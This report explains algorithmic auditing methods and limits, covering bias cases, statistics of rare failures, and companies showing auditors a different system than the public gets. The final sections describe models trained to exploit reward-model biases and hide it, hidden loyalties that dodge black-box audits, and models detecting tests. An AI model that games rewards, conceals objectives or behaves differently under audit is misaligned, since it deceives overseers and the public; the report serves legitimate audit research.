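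The audit could not establish why the gaps arose. The vendor didn't tell the agency or the auditors how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates. Analysts can filter candidates by sex and age on the platform, but the agency kept no record of the filters or search terms they used. The data also left out candidates' qualifications and experience. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that the data can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. Elsewhere she argues that women's preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts chose which vacancies to match them with. That goes too far, since analysts may have taken candidates' availability or experience into account.

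The records also contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to register older people, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. More detailed analysis of the same file can't show which happened, but the agency's original registration records might.

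## What did auditors with inside access find that outsiders could not?

Auditors with inside access have identified the causes of disparities and found practices that can't be detected from a system's outputs. But they rarely saw a whole system. A hospital, a Dutch city, the social media company X and a group of Uber drivers each supplied different information, and the gaps limited what auditors could conclude. Outsiders could have reached some of the same findings more slowly.

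### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its extra-care programme if the software's risk score placed them in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

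The researchers had scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, the insurance data behind those scores, and the patients' later costs and medical records. They also knew that the software had been trained to predict total medical spending in the following year. They had no contact with the software's maker until they finished the analysis.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. But Black and white patients with similar scores went on to cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked the scores only against cost, which they were designed to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

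The two results are consistent because Black patients' medical costs were $1,801 per year lower than those of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore give Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, even if, like this one, it does not receive race as an input.

To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

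| Training target | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the model's prediction target from cost to illness nearly doubled Black patients' share of the top group, but made the model somewhat worse at finding the most expensive patients.

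The study's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which comes from a different calculation. The researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The resulting figure measures how far the original selection was from one based on illness, but it doesn't predict what a new target would achieve.

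The hospital's enrolment records also let the researchers check whether doctors corrected the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each score level would have made that share 18.3%, so the doctors changed little. Enrolling those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

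An outsider could probably have guessed that the original target was cost, because in 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used products, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. But knowing the target would not have shown how sick patients with the same score were. ProPublica could look up new arrests in public court records, but medical records are confidential, so an outsider would still have needed a hospital's cooperation to measure the gap in health.

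### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model turned 315 pieces of information about each person into a risk score, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, 2023) explains how the news organisation Lighthouse Reports examined the model in detail.

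The reporters spent nearly two years getting the material. Rotterdam first released technical documents and the source code used to build the model, but refused to release the trained model, arguing that fraudsters could use it to avoid detection. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) recounts the reporters' reply that people can hardly change their age, the most influential input. The city agreed to release the model after an appeal hearing in September 2022. It never agreed to release the training data, but accidentally included them in a file of charts.

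The source code contained a script for checking whether the model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. The reporters could not tell from the script whether anyone had run it. The city said nobody had, but according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), it had run similar tests and found that some groups were overrepresented.

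With both the code and the data, the reporters could see how the city converted caseworkers' opinions into numbers. In one field, any written comment became a 1 and a blank became a 0. A comment that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as praise for that person's motivation.

The reporters needed the trained model to learn how it treated different groups. They ran it on two copies of the training data, making everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. Women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the city's high-risk threshold. When they instead varied how well everyone spoke Dutch, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to exceed the threshold as people with good Dutch.

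The reporters had to run the model to get these results, but they didn't need to inspect its weights. If Rotterdam had let outsiders submit invented recipients and see the scores, they could have run the same experiment. Seeing the code would still have helped them design it. The reporters used the code to find many of the more than 130 rules linking one input to another, such as the rule that anyone recorded as a parent must have at least one child. An outsider who didn't know these rules might have tested combinations of inputs that no real person could have.

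The reporters found that only 52 of the 12,707 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. The model therefore had very little evidence for giving young people higher scores. An outsider might have found this shortage without the individual records, since the charts that Rotterdam meant to release showed how each variable was distributed.

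The reporters considered the training data helpful but not essential to their experiment. That is fair for the paired tests, which gave mostly similar results on synthetic records. However, the reporters had generated those records from the real ones. Comparisons between existing groups were less consistent across the two datasets. Women were more likely than men to be rated high-risk in the real data, but slightly less likely in the synthetic data.

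Rotterdam did not disclose which people in the data had committed fraud, so the reporters could not calculate false positive rates. They could show that the model flagged parents more often than other people, but not whether it wrongly flagged them more often.

Lighthouse Reports got those error rates for a later model in Amsterdam. Its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city ran the reporters' tests on real outcomes and returned only totals, to comply with privacy law. Among applicants who did not need investigating, the first version of the model flagged 43.9% of those without Dutch nationality and 25.9% of Dutch applicants. But flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, 39.6% of the time compared with 33.3% for applicants without Dutch nationality. The two measures of fairness conflicted, as they had for COMPAS.

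Amsterdam then adjusted the model to reduce the disparity and tried it on incoming applications in 2023. In the trial, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, the reverse of the original bias. The reporters needed the trial's outcomes to discover this, because tests on the earlier data had suggested that the adjustment worked. They also had to trust the city's totals, much as Meta's reviewer relies on Meta's counts.

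### The published code of X

X, formerly Twitter, first published much of the code behind its recommendations in 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how far the code allowed this, using a version from September 2025 with about 615,000 lines.

The auditors started with the code that assembles a user's feed on X and traced each decision back to what produced it. Each trace ended either in code they could read or at something X had not released. They found 13 of these unreleased items, including the ranking models, the instructions given to X's language model Grok, and the criteria for giving "evergreen" posts extra distribution.

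The code shows the general method of ranking. A model predicts how likely the user is to like a post, reply to it or engage in other ways, and the system combines the predictions:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the probability of one kind of engagement, and each w is the weight X gives it. The released code contains 30 weights, all set to zero by default. With those values every post would score zero, so X must set the real ones elsewhere. An auditor can learn from the code which kinds of engagement the system predicts, but not how much weight X gives each one.

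It is also unclear whether paying for a blue checkmark increases a user's reach. In the 2023 code, X multiplied the scores of a paying user's posts by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers, but X still passes an author's verification status to the ranking model. That model is not in the release, so Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether the checkmark raises or lowers a score.

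They also found that Grok can label each post by political leaning. In the released code, this label has no effect on recommendations, so testing the feed could not have uncovered it. The system can also record how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user was shown. Both the labelling and the recording are off by default, and the code does not show whether X has turned them on.

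Reading code can also produce false findings. X had left old code in the release, including references to 36 settings that are no longer defined there. Some of these settings belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Bekavac and Mayer checked this code and found that the current system could no longer reach it. Without that check, they might have reported the filters as part of the current system.

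Even code that the system can reach may not be in use. X published a separate, rewritten version in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse, so their findings may not describe today's feed. Their audit is more useful as a guide to what to ask for next, because each dead end identifies a missing item. Approved researchers could request these items under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives them a route to non-public platform data.

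Outside tests can measure some effects that can't be determined from the code. *In Bad Faith* (2026) found that replies from verified accounts appeared at an average position of 32.8 under the posts it studied, compared with 59.8 for other accounts. This doesn't prove that the checkmark moved them up, since verified users may write replies that attract more engagement. An auditor could test that by buying verification for a random half of a set of similar accounts, then comparing the two groups' public view counts, which *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) used to detect changes in visibility. This experiment could measure the overall effect of paying, which Bekavac and Mayer could not, but it would not show how much of that effect came from the ranking model.

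### Uber drivers' records

Until Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, it advertised a fixed commission in the UK, most recently 25% of the fare. Under dynamic pricing, it sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers paid and barred them from asking passengers.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* by using data protection law, which entitles people in the UK and EU to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The non-profit Worker Info Exchange requested the data on behalf of drivers, and 258 of them shared the results. The files covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 and included passengers' fares and the time drivers spent waiting for work.

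Uber had said that its share of fares remained stable, and the records partly support this. Its average cut was still 25% after dynamic pricing. But the median was 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half the fare. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

An average of percentages can also hide a rise in what Uber keeps, because Uber took a larger share of higher fares. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The average cut is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. In the drivers' records, the amount left for Uber after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving.

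Drivers' hourly pay fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation and counting waiting time. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

The researchers could not establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers may have changed too. The drivers were volunteers, so people with complaints about Uber may have been more likely to join. The records lacked usable fares for the year before dynamic pricing, and the researchers had to match payments to trips by time because the files contained no trip numbers. The records also didn't include the pricing formula, so the researchers could not explain why Uber took a small cut of one fare and half of another.

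Researchers could have measured Uber's cut on new trips from outside, though more slowly, by taking rides and asking the drivers what they earned. In Colorado, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) initially proposed in *FairFare* that passengers scan a code in the car and enter their fare. They instead built a tool for drivers to share their trip histories, and collected more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers in 18 months. None of these methods would have recovered fares that British drivers had never been shown, so the researchers needed Uber's own records for those.

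Legal requests work less well where people are afraid to come forward. Lighthouse Reports also asked welfare recipients in Rotterdam to request their scores and the information behind them, but took months to find people willing to speak. The Uber study depended on an organisation that drivers already trusted and that could press the company to answer.

### What each kind of information answered

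The weights would have been the easiest of the five kinds of information to replace, because the reporters used Rotterdam's trained model mainly to calculate scores. Outsiders had no good substitute for records of past decisions or for code that does not affect outputs.

| Information | Question it answered | Could an outsider have found the answer another way? |
|---|---|---|
| Training target (health-risk score) | Why were Black patients sicker than white patients with the same score? | Partly. An industry report pointed to cost, but confirming the effect required patients' medical records. |
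| Training data (Rotterdam) | Did the model have enough examples of young people? | Yes, if the city had published the age distribution of the data. |
| Code (X) | Can the system label posts by political leaning and count what each user sees? | No, because the label does not affect the feed in the released code. |
| Weights (Rotterdam) | How does changing only a person's gender or language skills change the score? | Yes, if the city had allowed outsiders to query the model. |
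| Logs (Uber, and the pymetrics records) | What did the system do to real people over several years? | Only in part. Outsiders could sample new cases but not recover most past ones. |

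## How much can queries alone prove?

With enough queries, an auditor can show that a system treats two groups differently and estimate the size of the gap. Queries are much weaker evidence that a rare failure never happens, and they cannot establish why a system responds as it does. Audit results apply to the public only if the company gives the auditor the same system as everyone else.

### How many cases an auditor needs

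Suppose a hiring tool selects a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of another, and an auditor submits n independent cases from each. Chance makes the measured gap vary from one audit to the next, typically by one standard error (SE):

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

By the usual 5% standard, a measured gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 SE. If the true gap were exactly that large, about half of all audits would measure something smaller and miss it. For 80% of audits to find the gap, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gap must be another 0.84 SE larger, or 2.80 SE in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 SE and solving for n gives

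n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80, allowing for rounding. With selection rates of 50% and 40%, n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 cases per group.

| Selection rates | Gap | Impact ratio | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | 0.80 | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 5 points | 0.90 | 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | 2 points | 0.96 | 9,800 |
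| 10% and 8% | 2 points | 0.80 | 3,210 |
| 1% and 0.8% | 0.2 points | 0.80 | 35,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases an auditor needs. The number also rises as the selection rate falls. Among the three rows with an impact ratio of 0.80, the four-fifths threshold, an auditor needs about 90 times as many cases for a tool that selects one applicant in a hundred as for one that selects half.

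With about 450 impressions per ad, an audit of LinkedIn's job ads had an 80% chance of detecting a skew only if the skew was at least 9 percentage points.

Paired tests need fewer cases because both candidates in a pair have the same qualifications, so only split pairs, where the two candidates get different answers, add noise. If s is the share of split pairs and d is the gap, the auditor needs about 7.85 × (s − d²) / d² pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of Gao and colleagues' pairs. At that rate, 1,130 pairs are enough to detect a two-point gap, while an unpaired test needs 9,800 cases per group when selection rates are near 50%.

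### What a clean record can rule out

An auditor looking for a dangerous failure may find none at all. If a system fails with probability p on each test, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons whose patients had not yet had a particular complication.

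An auditor who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can therefore put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. If people use the system a million times a day, that allows anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the auditor would need three million tests without a failure.

Even this bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 10% of very long conversations, which make up 5% of its use, and never in shorter ones. It fails in 0.5% of real conversations, or 5,000 in a million. An auditor who submits only short questions will see no failures in 1,000 tests, and the calculated bound of 3,000 a day will be too low. Running a million more short tests would lower the bound even further below the real number.

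Auditors often don't know which situations are risky. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that black-box testing cannot determine whether a model is safe when risky contexts are rare relative to the number of tests. If one context in 10,000 is risky, 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing every risky context. The limit still holds when auditors choose each query based on earlier answers. The proof covers a worst case in which the model's answers in other contexts give no hint of the danger, and real failures may leave more clues.

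OpenAI's own figures show how misleading unrepresentative tests can be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares real ChatGPT use with the company's "challenging prompts", which come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe answers to the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, but in real use the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 responses. Neither model gave unsafe answers to the challenging prompts about extremism, but the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

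### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to make the tests resemble real use. They took people's conversations with an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. A grading model then counted the failures, and the researchers used the count to forecast how often the new model would fail after release.

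For kinds of disallowed content whose rate later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparisons, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. But for GPT-5.4's actual failure rates, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. In 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and the forecast was 1.7. The researchers attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product, and think better engineering could fix much of it.

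Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. An outsider could use them to tell a common failure from a rare one. They are less useful for comparing models, since they were right about which of two models behaved better only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

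Replaying conversations also cannot reveal a failure that none of them triggers. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

An audit can miss a rare failure even on a prompt it tests, because language models choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

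The second figure depends heavily on the software that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, by itself, mark 63% of requests as harmful at that sample size. False alarms were probably rarer than that, since another model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 17.9%. They could still account for part of the rise.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing the behaviour and extrapolate from the ten highest. They assume that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

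Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The negative natural logarithm of the rate has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 3.1 and then 2.0, which gives a forecast of about 5% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

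When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem but not to certify that a model is safe. The method also requires the test prompts to come from the same distribution as real ones, so it does not fix an unrepresentative test. In most of the experiments, the researchers used gray-box access, reading the model's output probabilities directly. With only black-box access, they had to sample 100 or more answers to each prompt.

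Deeper access reduces the number of samples these estimates need. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then scale down the weight of each harmful answer according to how much more likely the altered model was to give it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures directly, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. An outsider who can only send queries cannot use this method.

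*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only queries to estimate how often prompts produce extremely long answers. The researchers keep the prompts that produced the longest answers, generate variations of them and repeat. If, at each of four stages, a tenth of the prompts pass, the probability of passing all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. As few as 200 queries can be enough. A program assembles the prompts from another model's vocabulary, so they are not a sample of what people ask. Eshra and colleagues caution that their results allow comparisons between models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

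### Why answers cannot identify the mechanism

Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool with invented applicants who all graduated at 22 and have worked ever since. Rule A invites anyone with at least five years' experience, and rule B invites anyone aged 27 or over. The two rules agree on every applicant of this kind:

| Applicant | Age | Years of experience | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
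| Tested | 24 | 2 | Reject | Reject |
| Tested | 26 | 4 | Reject | Reject |
| Tested | 28 | 6 | Invite | Invite |
| Tested | 35 | 13 | Invite | Invite |
| Not tested: changed career | 40 | 2 | Reject | Invite |
| Not tested: started work at 18 | 24 | 6 | Invite | Reject |

Rule B uses age directly, but testing thousands more applicants like the first four wouldn't show whether the tool follows it. Adding the 40-year-old career changer would distinguish the two rules. Keita and colleagues did something similar when they varied names and descriptions separately. But other rules would still fit all the answers, such as rule A with an exception for a postcode the auditor never tried.

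An audit can test nearly every possible input and still leave millions of rules that fit its results. A form with ten yes-or-no questions allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of answers. An auditor who tests 1,000 of them leaves 24 untested. The tool could accept or reject each of those, so 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, are consistent with the audit.

Testing all 1,024 possible applicants would reveal the tool's decision on each one, but not how it reaches those decisions. A tool that checks postcodes against a list can reject exactly the same people as one that first guesses each applicant's ethnicity from the postcode. There was similar doubt about what caused the skew in Facebook's job ads.

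Auditors can use prior knowledge to narrow down which models could have produced the answers they see. If they know that a score is a constant plus a weighted sum of three inputs, four well-chosen queries are enough to work out the constant and all the weights. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) uses the term "auditor prior" for the set of models that an auditor could reasonably expect to find. Conclusions that depend on a prior are only as reliable as the prior, and this dependence was a weakness of Rudin and colleagues' attempt to reconstruct COMPAS.

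### Whether the public gets the tested system

All these calculations assume that the system answers the auditor as it answers everyone else. The best-known case in which a similar assumption failed is that of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had passed the official US laboratory test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagen models on the road and found nitrogen oxide emissions 5 to 35 times the legal limit. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software recognised the laboratory test and ran the full emission controls only during the test.

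Testing more cars in the laboratory would not have exposed the problem. The road measurements revealed the discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen admitted using the software only after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the following year.

An AI company can create a similar discrepancy by submitting a special version of a model for testing. In April 2025 the public ranking site LMArena, where people compare models' answers, listed a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta had released. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025).

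LMArena then tested the released version, which came 32nd according to a post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the earlier model's name and that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. The votes reflected genuine preferences, but for a model that the public could not download. LMArena could measure the difference between the two versions because Meta had published the released model's weights.

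A company can also give some users a weaker model than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, dated June 9, originally described safeguards that would make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), and Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, and it apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison 2026). Affected requests now go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8.

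Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but an outsider who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research before the change might still have mistaken a deliberate restriction for a lack of ability. Even an evaluator who had read the disclosure could not have told which answers the safeguards had weakened.

A mismatch can also arise when people use a model through a hosting company instead of its developer, as many do. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a host might, on purpose or by accident, answer with a smaller model than the one it advertises. A host might also do this for only some requests, which no single answer would reveal.

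*API-TAIL* (2026) describes how to detect partial substitution from the text of the answers. A host's legitimate settings, such as how much randomness it allows, change how typical the whole batch of answers is of the advertised model. A substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual under any of these settings. The researchers tested the method on 143,955 responses, including some from 26 services that ran the advertised model. Earlier methods that allowed for the same legitimate settings could not detect a 10% substitution in 200 requests. But the auditor has to calculate how likely the advertised model was to write each answer. Anyone can do this for a model with public weights, but for a closed model the auditor would need the developer's help.

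### What auditors can still guarantee

An auditor who relies on a single interface run by the company can certify only that interface's answers, which may differ from what the public gets. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that if the company controls the interface and its answers meet the fairness standard, no number of queries can distinguish a manipulated system from a fair one. They warn that the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act create this situation when companies comply through dedicated audit interfaces.

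*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that for models flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions, no strategy for choosing queries protects the auditor better than random sampling. Random sampling is still useful for measuring a gap, but it may give little guarantee against later changes.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how small. They suppose that after the audit the company may adopt any rule that gives the same answers on the audited cases. If the two groups are the same size, the gap in selection rates could still grow by

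(N − B) / S

N is the number of people whose decision would widen the gap if it changed, B is the number of cases the auditor can check, and S is the size of each group. For two groups of 1,000 people, each with a selection rate of 50%, N is 1,000. An auditor who checks the best possible 400 cases could still face a later gap of 60 percentage points. Checking 900 would reduce that gap to 10 points.

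The formula gives a worst case because it allows for the company changing every unaudited decision freely. An ordinary model applies one pattern to everyone, so its unaudited decisions can vary less. When Verma and colleagues tested two common kinds of model, the possible gaps were smaller than the formula gives. Larger audits narrowed the gaps further but did not eliminate them.

An auditor can do much better with a second source of evidence that the company does not control, such as the product's normal user interface. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite researchers who found discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. Such a discrepancy may be an innocent error, but nobody would have noticed it without the second source.

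The two sources need not match perfectly. Suppose the auditor has to infer people's gender from their names to compare the sources, and gets it right 94.2% of the time. An honest company would then produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, with less than a 5% chance of producing more than 12. If the company had altered a tenth of its answers, the auditor should expect about 19. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this level of accuracy in an experiment on American census records, and detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 such comparisons and 750 queries in total. The auditor must estimate the matching error from independent data, because a company that supplied the estimate could make suspicious mismatches look normal.

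Comparing sources also distinguishes a company that runs an unfair system and reports it honestly from one that shows the auditor something other than what it sells. These two findings call for different responses.

Unannounced tests avoid part of the problem. If an auditor uses ordinary accounts and the company cannot tell those queries from anyone else's, the auditor gets the answers other users would get, and the sample-size calculations apply again. The audits of face recognition and job ads had this advantage, since the researchers were ordinary customers. This approach works less well when the queries look unusual, as requests for dangerous information do, or when the model itself detects the test. Terms of service may also forbid the accounts an auditor needs.

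Data from real users, such as the Uber drivers' files, are harder for a company to stage because they record what people received in ordinary use. But volunteers who share their data may differ from other users, and a small panel can miss a small disparity.

Before a model's release, an outside tester has no ordinary users' answers to compare with its own. The tester can save the prompts and answers, repeat the prompts through an ordinary account after release, and look for differences. A difference could come from a legitimate late update, so the tester would still need the company's version records to explain it. Cryptographic proofs could provide stronger evidence that the tested and released models are the same, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulation does not yet support them.

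## Does inside access make audits more accurate?

Inside access makes some audits much more accurate but barely improves others. In one set of experiments, it was essential for detecting falsified answers but added little to measuring an average gap between two groups. When auditors searched language models for deliberately planted faults, inside access sometimes gave the best results, but in other tests querying the model worked better than using tools to read its internal values.

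### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue against black-box audits partly because a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter and may miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger. With white-box access, they can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of trying changes one by one. They can also fine-tune the model to look for dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show.

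Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, replied on her blog in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She took the paper's five criticisms in turn:

| Criticism of black-box audits | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors can't test every input, so they have to guess which ones matter. | Her audits use records of how a system treated real people, not invented inputs. |
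| Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately. | An audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. |
| A system can pass the tests despite flawed reasoning. | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests. |
| Explanations based only on outputs are often unreliable. | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm instead. |
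| The results give little help in fixing a fault. | Repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who also did them would have a conflict of interest. |

The two sides disagree about what an audit is for. O'Neil accepts that black-box audits can't locate or repair a fault, but she thinks an auditor's job is done once it is clear whether a system harms people. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to trace faults to their source and to find failures that have not happened yet.

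Some of the disagreement is about terminology. O'Neil gets historical records from companies that hire her or regulators that demand them, and an outsider who can only send queries doesn't have these records. Casper and colleagues would count much of this as outside-the-box access. O'Neil's example is the health-risk software that underserved Black patients, a harm researchers could measure only because a hospital gave them its data. A system that nobody has used yet has no such records.

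O'Neil's third reply is weakest when failures are rare, because an auditor can't easily show that a system passes consistently. A system that fails 0.3% of the time could still pass 1,000 tests in a row. If inside access helps auditors both detect and explain such faults, it matters even on O'Neil's narrower view of an audit. Researchers have tested this by planting faults in models and seeing which auditors find them.

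### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents that described about 50 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or include needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of those biases and to hide that it was doing so. A user might notice one or two of these habits, but the auditors had to find the objective that connected them.

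Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team limited to queries failed, while a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded.

This is weak evidence by itself. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the query-only team. Teams also differ in skill, and the same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. When a team has both the weights and the training data, its result can't show how much each contributed.

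To get more attempts, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. Its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They concluded that the training-data search and the internal tools were key to winning. However, they had also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model might be lower. The agent also struggled with things that people don't, such as keeping track of a long investigation, so the tools that helped it most may not be the most helpful to a human team.

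Another experiment suggests that access to training data helps auditors. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that a set of standard query techniques never exposed a model's hidden loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured, but a monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out the planted examples.

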